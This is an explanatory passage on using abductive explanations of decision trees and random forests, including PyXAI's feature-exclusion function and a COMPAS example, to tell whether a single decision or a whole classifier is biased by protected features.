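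*On Preferred Abductive Explanations for Decision Trees and Random Forests* advises leaving protected features out of explanations whenever possible. This is defensible for a single decision, because a minimal reason without protected features proves that the decision isn't biased. But it also removes the evidence that the classifier is biased. If the college followed this advice, Lisa would receive {grades, exam} and never learn that the college's rule favours rich hometowns.

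PyXAI's *Preferences* page describes a function that excludes chosen features from explanations and returns an empty list if no explanation is left. For a decision tree with only the protected features excluded, an empty list means that the decision is biased, so a bank should treat it as a warning, not a technical failure. For majoritary reasons in a random forest, an empty list only suggests bias, because a set of unprotected features may be sufficient for the forest as a whole without being sufficient for a majority of its trees individually.

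By these criteria, the prediction about the man in the COMPAS example isn't biased by race or sex, because the returned reason contains neither. The tree is biased by both, because some of the other reasons contain them. But as with the defendant who was "not Asian", the proof covers every combination of values, so the two inputs that the tree treats differently might describe impossible people. An auditor should ask to see both inputs, because the case against the model is strong if they could describe real people.

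An incomplete list of reasons can mislead an auditor. In the earlier example with reasons {X, Z} and {X, Y}, suppose Z is protected. A program that misses {X, Y} would wrongly report that the decision is biased, and one that misses {X, Z} would fail to reveal that the classifier is biased. An auditor can check the classifier without relying on the list by using the minimal global sufficient set.
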